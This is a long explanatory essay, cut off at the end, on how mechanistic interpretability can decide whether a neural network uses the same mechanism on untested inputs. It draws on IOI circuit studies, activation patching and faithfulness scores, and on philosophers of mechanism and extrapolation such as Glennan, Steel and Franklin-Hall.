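# Deciding when a neural network is using the same mechanism: level of detail, target behavior and prediction on untested inputs

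## What mechanisms and circuits are, and how they are used to predict untested behavior

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how neural networks work inside. A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts. Engineers choose this procedure, but nobody chooses the steps by which the finished network turns an input into an output. Researchers try to recover those steps by examining and altering the network's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists its aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling what networks do.

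Predicting untested behavior matters because a language model can receive far more prompts than anyone could try beforehand, and some of them will look unlike anything in the tests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the ability to predict behavior in untested settings as necessary for judging whether a system is safe in new situations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the internals of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, expresses the hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that looks safe in training will be safe in deployment. It adds that the analysis of the internals must also hold on unfamiliar inputs for this to work.

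People often argue that a neural network will behave well on untested inputs because a certain mechanism produced its good behavior in tests and the same mechanism will handle the new inputs. The strength of this argument depends on what "same mechanism" means. Philosophers of science were studying what a mechanism is long before researchers looked for mechanisms in language models.

### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

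For much of the twentieth century, philosophers thought that explaining an event meant deriving it from a law of nature. But biologists mostly explain something like protein production by describing the parts of the cell that do it and how those parts work together. Around the start of the twenty-first century, a group of philosophers now known as the new mechanists set out to define what such descriptions refer to.

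In 1996, Stuart Glennan gave arguably the first definition of a mechanism underlying a behavior, as a complex system that produces the behavior through the interaction of its parts, according to direct causal laws. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, objected that neurobiology and molecular biology rarely have such laws. They defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes", running from set-up conditions to finishing conditions. Entities are things, such as a neurotransmitter molecule and the receptor on the next nerve cell, and activities are what they do, such as diffusing across the gap and binding. "Regular" means that the mechanism works in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. By 2002, Glennan had replaced the laws with stable generalizations about how a change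 in one part changes another.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organization. Their example is the heart. Its chambers contract and relax, its valves stop blood from flowing backwards, and the timing of these operations lets it pump blood.

These definitions differ over laws, regularity and function. Glennan and others later settled on a "minimal" definition that keeps what the earlier ones share. Under this definition, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts "whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for the phenomenon" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Mechanisms in Science*, 2015). The definition leaves out function to include mechanisms that serve no purpose, and regularity to include those that work only once or erratically.

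Dropping regularity from the definition matters for prediction. Under the 2000 definition, calling something a mechanism implies that it will do the same thing again under the same conditions, so a forecaster only has to check whether the conditions are the same. The minimal definition doesn't imply this, so a forecaster has to show separately that the mechanism works regularly, and over what range of conditions. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's yeast example shows why the range matters. Yeast cells ferment only when glucose and a molecule called ADP are present and oxygen is absent. When oxygen is added, the same cells stop fermenting, even though their parts are intact.

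All the new mechanists agree that a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something, a principle philosophers sometimes call Glennan's Law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from this that relevance to the phenomenon determines a mechanism's boundaries. For example, the chest wall is not part of the heart's mechanism for pumping blood, though the valves and chambers are. But the chest wall is part of the mechanism for the thump a doctor hears through a stethoscope, because it carries the sound.

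Machamer and colleagues also distinguish mechanisms by their entities and activities, their start and finish conditions, and their functional roles. They do not say what to conclude when these criteria conflict, as when the same parts start from different conditions and end in a new state. Such conflicts are probably usual when a network receives an unfamiliar input.

Work from 2025 onward explicitly applies this philosophy to neural networks. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, hold that the field ultimately seeks mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense. They add that it cannot contrast "inner" mechanism with "outer" behavior as sharply as its practitioners often do, because the search for a mechanism starts from a description of some behavior. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, treats neurons,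 layers and circuits as the philosophers' entities and the operations on them as the activities. In an image classifier, the final class probabilities mark the finishing condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include causal-mechanistic explanation in their definition of the field.

### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all the relevant experiments use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability.

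The network computes in layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and researchers say that a head "attends to" the positions it takes information from. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks transform the information at each position separately. Every component reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it. Later components read the updated total, so each component can affect all those after it.

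A transformer can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and MLP blocks, with an edge wherever the output of one node enters the input of another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied more than any other, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in it in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. One could instead choose single neurons as nodes, which would give a finer graph.

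The standard example of a behavior to explain in this graph is indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

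### Circuits, patching and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of the graph's nodes and edges that researchers think is responsible for some behavior. To test whether a component matters, they ablate it by replacing its activity with another value, then check how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, an average, or the component's activity on a different input. This last method is called activation patching.

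To test a whole circuit by patching, a researcher needs inputs in pairs. The clean input elicits the behavior, and the corrupted input resembles it but does not. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", so that "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely. They run the network on the corrupted sentence and store the activity on every edge. Then they run it on the clean sentence, leaving the edges inside the circuit alone and overwriting all the others with the stored values. In symbols, each node receives the sum, over its incoming edges *e*, of

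i_e · z + (1 − i_e) · z′

where z is what the sending node outputs in the current run, z′ is what it output in the corrupted run, and i_e is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every edge in the circuit, this is just the ordinary network on the clean sentence. With none, it is the network on the corrupted one.

If the behavior survives, the circuit is faithful. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write the usual score as

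f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the measure of behavior, typically a logit difference, G is the full network, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. Suppose the full network has a logit difference of 3.6 on some IOI sentences, the empty circuit 0.1, and the circuit under test 2.9. Then f = (2.9 − 0.1) / (3.6 − 0.1) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the behavior that ablating everything removes. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full network and 0 if it matches the empty circuit. Scores can fall outside that range. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the right name's logit, and a circuit that left such heads out could score above 1.

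Their own circuit for IOI has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three of the classes carry out a procedure that a person could follow:

1. Duplicate Token Heads detect that a name ("John") has occurred before.
2. S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence, steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name Mover Heads attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

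With all other heads ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, so Wang and colleagues report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. They didn't subtract an empty-circuit baseline, so this percentage is not quite the same measure as the f above.

It can be hard to say what belongs to a mechanism. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally carry the name to the output began to do so. They called these Backup Name Mover Heads and included them in the circuit. It is less clear whether these heads belong to the mechanism for IOI on an ordinary sentence, where they have little effect.

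A faithful circuit is also less than a mechanism in the philosophers' sense, because it lists only parts and connections, and a mechanism includes what the parts do. In the IOI case, Wang and colleagues ran further experiments on each class of head to find this out. In a related distinction, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's. The score f measures only outputs, over a chosen set of inputs.

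### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in place, the argument from tested to untested behavior looks like this:

1. On the tested inputs, the network showed behavior B.
2. Mechanism M produced B on those inputs.
3. M is also at work on the new input.
4. So the network will show B on the new input.

For premise 3 to be true, whatever processes the new input must be the "same mechanism", M, which presupposes a rule for what counts as M again. Premise 2 relies on a similar but less obvious assumption, that a single mechanism produced the behavior on all the tested inputs. Rai and colleagues point out that the standard methods for finding circuits rely on this assumption too. These methods average each edge's importance over the whole dataset and return one circuit, without checking whether the network processed all the examples the same way.

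The conclusion follows from premise 3 only if M produces B whenever it operates, a regularity that the minimal definition left out. Defining "at work" as "producing B" would make the conclusion follow, but premise 3 would then assume what the argument is meant to show. If "at work" instead means that certain parts are active in a certain way, a researcher can check premise 3 without looking at the output, but needs separate evidence that M produces B.

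Wang and colleagues tested this link. Their circuit picks out the right name by noticing which name occurs twice, so they wrote passages in which both names do. In one passage, John and Mary go to the store, an added sentence has Mary enjoying a good day, and the model must then predict the name of the person to whom John gave some milk. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the original sentences, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the model made errors only 0.4% of the time, so simply adding a sentence did not cause the increase.

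This prediction from internals succeeded, though it predicted failure rather than good behavior, and Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such passages without knowing the circuit. What it means for the argument depends on whether we define M by its parts or by its start conditions. If we define M by its parts, it seems to be at work on the new passages, because the same heads detect repeated names and these passages contain two. Premises 1 to 3 then hold, but the conclusion is false for almost a quarter of the passages. If we define M by its start conditions, a passage with two repeated names lies outside M's range, so premise 3 fails and the argument does not apply.

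Even the part-by-part verdict is uncertain. On these passages the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover. Taken literally, the three-step procedure would discard both names and leave none to output, yet the model still preferred "Mary" in about 77% of cases.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) put this argument into practice in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Here B is giving the correct answer. For each of five tasks, including IOI, they started with a simple causal model of how the network solves familiar examples and located the causal model's key intermediate variable in the network's activity. They then made the inputs unfamiliar in ways that should not matter, such as by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign in a question about whether an item's price falls within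 a range.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks premise 3 one input at a time. It copies the value of the key variable from the run on the new input into runs on familiar inputs. If those runs now give the same answer that the network gave to the new input, that answer appears to have come through the key variable and depended little on the background, so the method predicts that the answer is correct. Huang and colleagues scored the predictions by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. On unfamiliar inputs, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which used the model's confidence or internal activity chosen without regard to its causal role.

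This supports the idea that knowing whether a network is using the same mechanism helps predict its behavior, but the support is statistical, in the form of a better ranking of answers. It also depends on Huang and colleagues' stated assumption that a network that is consistently right must be using a systematic solution, and that it will keep using that solution when it gets unseen examples right.

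A network's internals can also be used to predict its behavior without relying on claims about the mechanism that produces it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that, on synthetic tasks, attention patterns on familiar inputs revealed which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar ones, even when the network did not rely on those patterns to carry out the rule. Such predictions can be good, but they are based on a correlation observed across many trained networks and do not use premises 2 and 3.

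Safety arguments tend to need a broader premise 3, one that covers all the inputs a system will receive rather than a single new one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* mentions an especially ambitious claim, that a model contains no mechanism that would cause it to deliberately behave undesirably. To defend that claim, one would have to survey every mechanism in the network, which requires knowing where one mechanism stops and another begins.

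### Across inputs and across networks

Researchers speak of the same mechanism across different networks as well as across different inputs to one network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) sorts earlier comparisons of circuits by whether the researchers varied the task, the model or its stage of training, or the inputs within one task.

Within one network, we can identify a part by its position. Head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a Name Mover Head, has the same weights for every input sentence, so we can check whether it is doing what it did before. In a separately trained network, the head in that position need not have a similar job, so a claim of sameness has to rest on what the parts do and how they fit together. When Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the choice of name, but not all of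 these heads attended to the two names. Whether this is the same IOI mechanism or a related one depends on how much two mechanisms can differ and still count as the same.

Biologists often face this second situation. They learned much of what they know about nerve signals from the squid's giant axon, which is large enough to study easily, and then had to find out how far the account held elsewhere. Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue that researchers generalize in this way based on similarity to a well-studied case, then check the generalization by experiment in each new organ or species. They acknowledge the philosopher Nelson Goodman's objection that any two things are alike in endlessly many respects, but reply that scientists do seem to have a sense of which respects are relevant. Physiologists have had decades to develop that sense for animals such as squid and cows, while researchers studying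 neural networks have had much less time.

The network and the inputs often change together. A developer tests one version of a model, trains it further, and releases the result to the public. To predict the released model's behavior from a mechanism found in the tested version, the developer has to argue that the same mechanism operates with new weights as well as on new prompts.

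## Defining the behavior without assuming the prediction

The argument from tested to untested behavior must specify the mechanism M. Since a mechanism is always a mechanism for some behavior, the obvious way to specify M is by what it does, but this can make the argument circular. If "M" means "whatever makes the network do B on every input", then nobody can know that the network is using M on a new input without already knowing that it will do B there.

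Whether the argument is circular depends on whether M is defined by the network's behavior on all inputs, by its behavior on the tested inputs only, or by its internal structure.

### Copying a number or taking a remainder

Suppose a network receives a whole number from 0 to 15 and outputs a whole number. A researcher tests it on 0 to 7 and gets the same number back each time. The rule "output x" fits these results, and so does "output x mod 8", where x mod 8 is the remainder after dividing x by 8. The two rules first differ at 8, where "output x" gives 8 and "output x mod 8" gives 0.

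If a network's behavior on all inputs determines which mechanism it has, copying and taking the remainder are different mechanisms, but the tests cannot show which one produced the results. Saying that the network was copying already implies that it outputs 8 when it receives 8. Premise 2 therefore contains the prediction, although it seemed to describe only the tested inputs, and premise 3 only repeats that prediction.

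If behavior on 0 to 7 is enough to determine the mechanism, premise 2 is trivially true. A network that copies its input and one that returns the remainder after dividing by 8 then have the same mechanism, "whatever returns x on 0 to 7". Knowing that a network has this mechanism doesn't help predict whether it will output 8 or 0 when given 8.

We can avoid this circularity by comparing the networks' internal wiring. Suppose that numbers enter and leave each network as four binary digits, so that 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000. In the copying network, four connections each carry one digit from input to output. The remainder network lacks the connection for the leftmost digit, so that digit always comes out as 0. This difference in wiring shows that the mechanisms are different, without anyone having to look at either network's output for 8.

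But a researcher still has to decide which connections count as part of the mechanism. On 0 to 7 the leftmost digit is always 0, so the extra connection in the copying network carries 0 in every test. Ablating it, either with a zero or with its activity on another tested number, changes nothing. A search for the smallest faithful circuit on those inputs would therefore return the other three connections in both networks, with a perfect faithfulness score of 1. If the researcher calls this three-connection circuit M, then M works as it should on input 8 in both networks, carrying three zeros, yet the copying network outputs 8 and the other outputs 0.

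Identifying M by its structure removes the circularity, but predicting the output on a new input also requires knowing that nothing outside M will affect that output. Ablations on tested inputs can't show this if some part outside M is inactive on all of those inputs.

Real networks seem to have parts like this. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training strings fitted equally well the rule that a valid string has as many opening as closing parentheses and the rule that its parentheses nest properly. The string ")(" separates the rules, because it has equal numbers but does not nest. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings that separate the rules, some networks counted, some checked nesting, and a small group went by the first symbol alone. That group could not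 have been using this shortcut on the familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid training strings wrong.

The researchers then forced every attention head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. This reduced the networks' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24), so knowing which parts mattered on familiar inputs was a poor guide to which parts mattered on new ones.

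Researchers comparing separately trained networks have even more structures to choose from. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which parts of two models might correspond: what they do, where they are in the network, when they appear in training, how they interact with other parts, and which region of the space of possible weights they occupy. Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with nine training runs of each size. These heads appeared at about the same time in every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied much more. They therefore correspond well in timing but often not in position. The researcher also has to choose how finely to describe the structure, and only tests on held-out inputs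 can show whether such choices are arbitrary.

### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists face a similar problem when they feed a chemical to rats to find out whether it causes cancer in people. The result applies to people only if rats and people are alike in the relevant ways. Checking this seems to require knowing how the chemical acts in people, which would make the rat study unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel discussed this problem as the "extrapolator's circle" in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

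Khosrowi (2019) gives a schematic example in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Suppose that X causes Y through Z in one population. To extend this finding to a second population, one would want to check that X causes Z and Z causes Y there. But someone who has checked both can already conclude that X causes Y in the second population, so the evidence from the first is redundant.

The same is true of the copying network. Anyone who has read all four connections can calculate the output for 8 by hand, so the prediction doesn't depend on the tests on 0 to 7. This is practical for four connections, but for a network with billions of weights, calculating the output from all of them amounts to running the network.

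Steel considered an easy answer, simple induction, which means assuming that what holds in rats holds in people unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, an essay on Steel's book, Trott points out that under this rule, the less anyone knows about either species, the better justified an extrapolation looks.

Steel answers that a researcher can know enough about the target without knowing everything about it. In his method, comparative process tracing, the researcher first works out the mechanism in the animal stage by stage, then compares animals and humans only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the outcome. The most useful stages to compare are late ones that every earlier influence has to pass through. If the chemical's effect reaches such a stage in humans too, any differences at earlier stages did not stop it.

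His main example is aflatoxin, a group of toxins from mold. Aflatoxin causes cancer in rats, but experiments found no such effect in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too, and deliberately exposing people to aflatoxin would have been unethical. So the question was whether people respond to aflatoxin more like rats or mice.

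The body processes aflatoxin in two phases. According to Steel, whom Trott quotes, phase I was similar in mice, rats and humans, though faster in mice. In phase II, mice detoxified the product extremely well, while rats and humans did not. The product also bound to DNA in rat liver cells, and those cells had unusually many mutations of one type. Researchers found the same type of mutation in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was the better model, although they had not traced the whole path from exposure to tumor in a living person. They would have had no reason to prefer the rat if they had compared only phase I.

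Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, sets out the theorem behind this method. Suppose a factor promotes an effect in the animal, and the routes by which it acts do not have opposing effects. Then it also promotes the effect in humans if and only if some humans have the mechanism in undisrupted form. This gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Russo adds that it does not identify the human mechanism either, because different mechanisms can produce the same statistics. Philosophers also disagree about whether Steel escapes the circle. Khosrowi notes that Reiss (2010), in a review of *Across the Boundaries*, questioned whether the aflatoxin researchers did.

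Khosrowi's own objection matters more for networks. By the time of the aflatoxin research, people had already eaten the toxin and some had cancer, so the question was what had caused it. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. In predictive extrapolation, neither the cause nor the effect has occurred in the target yet, so there may be nothing to compare. For example, free bed nets might reduce malaria in one region because people hang them over their beds, but people in another region might use them for fishing. No survey can record how people there use the nets until someone hands them out. Handing them out would show directly whether they reduce malaria, which again makes the evidence from the first region unnecessary. Khosrowi tentatively suggests asking local people and experts what would happen.

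### Reading a network partway through

Predicting what a network will do on an untested input is predictive extrapolation. Unlike Khosrowi's policy analysts, researchers can give the input to a copy of the network, stop the computation after some layer, and compare the activity there with what they saw in tests, before there is any output. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares four strategies and argues that an extrapolation is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are similar. Comparing activity inside the network is more direct than most comparisons in biology.

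A network's activity at this point carries information about what comes next. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers called probes on the activity of language models that had read a question but not yet begun to answer. In models with 7 to 70 billion weights, probes trained on trivia questions predicted whether the answer would be correct, and they also worked on other sets of factual questions. The probes were more accurate than predictions made by asking the model how confident it was, which is the nearest equivalent to Khosrowi's interviews about bed nets.

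*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) forecasts a model's average activity over its whole answer from its activity while it reads the prompt. Forecasters trained on 500,000 prompts also worked on two datasets of other kinds. The forecasts retained some information about whether the answer would show behaviors such as deception.

Neither result shows that the mechanism is the same, though. He and Jiralerspong could forecast the answers of two newer models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, almost as well from the activity of an older model, Qwen2.5, reading the same prompt as from the newer models' own activity. Activity in Qwen2.5 is not part of the mechanism that produces Gemma 4's answer. The forecasts probably rely largely on information about the prompt that any capable model extracts.

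Comparative process tracing requires the researcher to compare a stage that matters for the outcome, as well as to forecast accurately. Huang and colleagues did this with the key variables of their causal models, and their results support Steel's advice to look downstream. Some representations in early layers strongly affected the output but were weak predictors of whether it would be correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these early values easily whether or not its final answer is right. Similarly, the mouse looked the same as the rat through phase I and differed at the next step.

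A comparison can also be made too far downstream. Activity at the very end of the last layer determines the output, so comparing it is just another way of reading the output. Huang and colleagues' best method, counterfactual simulation, needs the network's output on the new input, so it can help check whether that output is correct but can't forecast it. Their other method, value probing, reads only the key variable and can run before the network answers, but it usually predicted less well. On IOI sentences with names from another language, value probing had an AUC-ROC of 0.61 and counterfactual simulation had 0.997, while guessing would give 0.5.

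A researcher also can't assume, without checking, that a part of the network will keep its old role. In the parentheses experiment, some heads attended either to positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones or to all the other positions, depending on how the string ended. The unfamiliar strings all ended in a way that should have made these heads attend to the other positions, but *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* reports that a quarter of the heads consistently did the opposite.

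When a network is producing one short answer, there is often no good reason to stop it halfway, because letting it finish would settle the matter. Stopping it makes more sense when the output is a long series of actions that someone may want to prevent. Stopping doesn't help with inputs that nobody has written yet, which are most of what a released model will receive. For those inputs, a developer is in much the same position as the people planning to hand out bed nets, except that the developer can already inspect the weights.

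### Revising the behavior

So far B has stayed fixed while the researcher looked for M, but in practice scientists often revise both. In their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson called this reconstituting the phenomenon. Scientists study the parts, learn that they had misdescribed what they set out to explain, and describe it again.

One reason to do so is that the first description is usually incomplete. Kaiser and Krickel (2016) argue in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena* that describing a phenomenon by its input and output is not enough. An action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell, starts with a stimulus and ends by activating neighboring cells. But a cell could in principle link that stimulus to that result without the typical pattern of current in between, and neuroscientists want to explain that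 pattern too. Following the philosopher Carl Craver, they hold that a full description also covers the conditions that start the phenomenon, prevent it or change its features.

They also argue that a mechanism explains what an object actually does, such as a muscle fiber contracting, and not its disposition to do it. An object can have a disposition it never shows, whereas a mechanism exists only while its parts are doing something. If they are right, the circuit a researcher finds explains what the network did on particular occasions. "The network returns whatever number it receives" describes a disposition, which also covers occasions that haven't happened yet. Inferring the disposition from the circuit therefore needs separate support.

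A mechanism includes only the parts relevant to the behavior being explained, so redescribing that behavior can change the mechanism. Kaiser's *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* discusses the worry that a mechanism's boundaries then exist only relative to scientists' interests. A more practical worry is that a researcher whose prediction fails can redescribe the behavior so that the failure no longer counts.

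Suppose the number network outputs 0 for 8. The researcher could describe its behavior as "output x, except for 8", which fits all the data but has no basis in the wiring. This description predicts 9 for 9, and when the network outputs 1 instead, the researcher will need a second exception. Suppose the researcher looks at the wiring, finds no connection for the leftmost digit and changes the description to "output x mod 8". This predicts 1 for 9 and 2 for 10, and either prediction could turn out to be wrong. The researcher could also legitimately narrow the behavior to "output x for numbers below 8", because the missing connection explains the limit, but would then have no prediction for numbers from 8 up.

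The IOI passages that repeat both names are a real example. Knowing that the circuit detects repeated names, one could limit the behavior to passages that repeat only one of the two names. Experiments on individual heads independently support that limit, and anyone can apply it by counting names, without running the model. It also excludes the passages where Wang and colleagues found the extra errors. Limiting the behavior to "passages on which GPT-2 small prefers the right name" would remove every counterexample, but nobody could use that definition to make predictions.

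Even a legitimate revision must be tested on new cases, because the cases that prompted it can't also serve as evidence for it. If a developer forecasts good behavior on all requests and then narrows the forecast to requests in English, failures in other languages are still failures of the released system, and they should be included when calculating how often the developer's forecasts come true.

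### What the statement has to contain

The circular version of the argument identified M by the network's actual outputs on untested inputs. Defining B on those inputs is not circular, because "output x" has a definite meaning for input 8 whether or not any network conforms to it, just as an exam can have an answer key before anyone takes it. So a statement of the target behavior should specify what would count as B on the untested inputs, while leaving open whether the network will do it.

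Huang and colleagues define their tasks roughly this way. In the price task, the input variables are a lower bound, an upper bound and the price of an item, and the right answer is yes exactly when the price is strictly between the bounds. A template turns these numbers, which range from 0 to 20, into a question, and everything else in the question is background. The currency sign is background, so changing dollars to lira doesn't change the right answer, which anyone can work out without running the network. The definition leaves open whether the change affects the network, whose accuracy in fact fell from 96% to 91%.

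An argument about mechanisms also needs a rule for which inputs the claim covers, and the researcher must be able to apply that rule without seeing the output. The argument should list which of those inputs the researcher has tested and which conditions should prevent or change the behavior. It needs a measure and a tolerance, since "gives the right name the higher logit" and "does so 99% of the time" are different claims. It also has to describe M in terms of internal activity that someone can check on a new input, and the researcher has to settle that description before looking at the output.

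For the number network, the statement could be that the network should output the number it receives, for every whole number from 0 to 15 written as four binary digits. Tests cover 0 to 7. M consists of four connections that each carry one digit unchanged, and nothing else affects the output. A researcher can look for the fourth connection before the network receives an 8. If that connection is missing, the researcher should predict that the network will get 8 wrong.

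## Choosing how much detail the description should have

We can describe the number network by its four connections, as a single part that returns its input, or by every transistor in the computer that runs it. All these descriptions can be true at once, but whether the same mechanism is at work on a new input depends on which one we choose. If M is the whole network, M is at work on every input, so premise 3 is trivially true. Premise 3 is almost always false if M is the exact activity inside a large network on one input, because that activity almost never occurs again.

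A useful description of M has to fall between these extremes. Philosophers disagree about whether anything besides habit and convenience determines where.

### Four models of one neuron

Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that the new mechanists have not explained what makes one description of a mechanism better than another. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitter at one end (the axon terminal) when, and only when, neurotransmitter reaches its receiving branches (the dendrites). She describes four models of this behavior. All four are true of the neuron and describe organized parts that change over time and link the input to the output.

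The first description is the textbook account. Neurotransmitter binds to channels in the dendrite's membrane, the channels open, and sodium ions rush in. This changes the local voltage, which opens more channels, and the process spreads along the cell. At the axon terminal, calcium enters and small sacs release their neurotransmitter.

The second model replaces one of these steps with a side effect. Suppose the membrane always vibrates slightly when neurotransmitter binds, and the vibration affects nothing else. Binding is then followed by vibration, and vibration by calcium entry, but the vibration does not cause the calcium to enter. Franklin-Hall calls this a causation error.

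The third model divides the neuron into four large chunks between the dendrites and the axon terminal. Neurotransmitter changes the state of the first quarter, which changes the second, and so on until the last quarter releases neurotransmitter. Each of these causal claims is true, but no biologist would accept the model as an explanation, because it makes a carving error. The fourth model describes the neuron atom by atom and makes a zooming error. Atoms are good parts, but they are far too small for this phenomenon.

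Experiments can expose the causation error. If someone stops the vibration and the neuron still releases neurotransmitter, the vibration was not a cause. Ablation is the equivalent test in neural networks. The quarter-neuron and atomic models are harder to rule out because they describe the causes correctly.

### Why quarter-neurons pass the tests

Franklin-Hall considers four requirements that Carl Craver proposed in 2007 for distinguishing real components from arbitrary pieces.

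The first is robustness, which means that scientists can detect a component with several independent kinds of device. But devices detect properties, and the scientist decides where one part ends and the next begins. An electron micrograph, for example, records the density of the material in each region of a cell but doesn't mark which regions are components. Ordinary instruments can measure the properties of a quarter of a neuron as well as those of a channel.

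Manipulability requires that changing the component can change something else, and plausibility requires that the component exists in healthy, natural conditions, not only in contrived laboratory ones. Quarter-neurons easily meet both requirements.

The last requirement, stability, is more promising. A component should have a cluster of properties that persists when background conditions change. Quarter-neurons qualify if any stable property will do, but if components must be as stable as possible, only the basic particles of physics qualify, since many proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity. Franklin-Hall tries a compromise on the mechanists' behalf, in which the properties that matter for the behavior must be stable wherever the behavior itself is. Quarter-neurons still qualify. The only property that matters here is that a quarter-neuron passes the signal on, and it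 does this at least as reliably as the whole neuron works, even though it changes in some way whenever anything inside it changes. To object that this is an artificial property for a quarter-neuron to have, mechanists would need an account of which properties are natural, and Franklin-Hall says they do not provide one.

Craver also proposed a more sophisticated test called mutual manipulability. A part is a component if changing it can change the behavior of the whole, and if triggering the whole's behavior can change what the part does. Quarter-neurons pass this test too, because damaging one can stop the release, and exposing the neuron to neurotransmitter changes the state of all four.

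The mechanists could accept whatever parts scientists use. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as any group that taxonomists call a species, which doesn't help someone who wants to know what the taxonomists are tracking. She concludes that the mechanists' account is unfinished, not that it is wrong.

We can easily build the same kind of model for a transformer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so we can divide it into four blocks of three. Changing the prompt changes the activity in every block, each block affects the next, and the last produces the logits. Ablating any block would ruin the output. This "quarter-network" model is true and causal, and it applies equally to every task the network performs.

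Some mechanists instead require that a part interact more strongly within itself than with other parts, a criterion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Herbert Simon's work on complex systems. This probably does count against quarter-neurons, because the boundary between two of them runs through the middle of a continuous cell, while a channel is a single molecule held together by its own bonds. The criterion is less helpful for transformers, where all the components read from and write to one residual stream. Glennan originally set a stricter requirement, that it should be possible in principle to take a part out and study its properties in another context. The encyclopedia notes that this may exclude the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms.

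### Which details make a difference

Zooming errors, in which an explanation has the wrong amount of detail, raise a separate problem. Mechanists usually advise explaining a behavior by the parts one level down, and then explaining those parts separately if anyone asks. Franklin-Hall objects that "one level down" has no clear meaning until we know which pieces are components. She also asks why anyone should stop there. If describing a mechanism's parts improves an explanation, describing the parts of those parts should improve it further, all the way down to physics.

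Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that mechanistic explanations often work by leaving out what the parts are made of and describing only how they are connected. The three-step account of the IOI circuit is abstract in this way, because it describes a procedure without giving any weights. *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) goes further and argues that even an ideally complete explanation leaves details out, because the phenomenon it explains is general.

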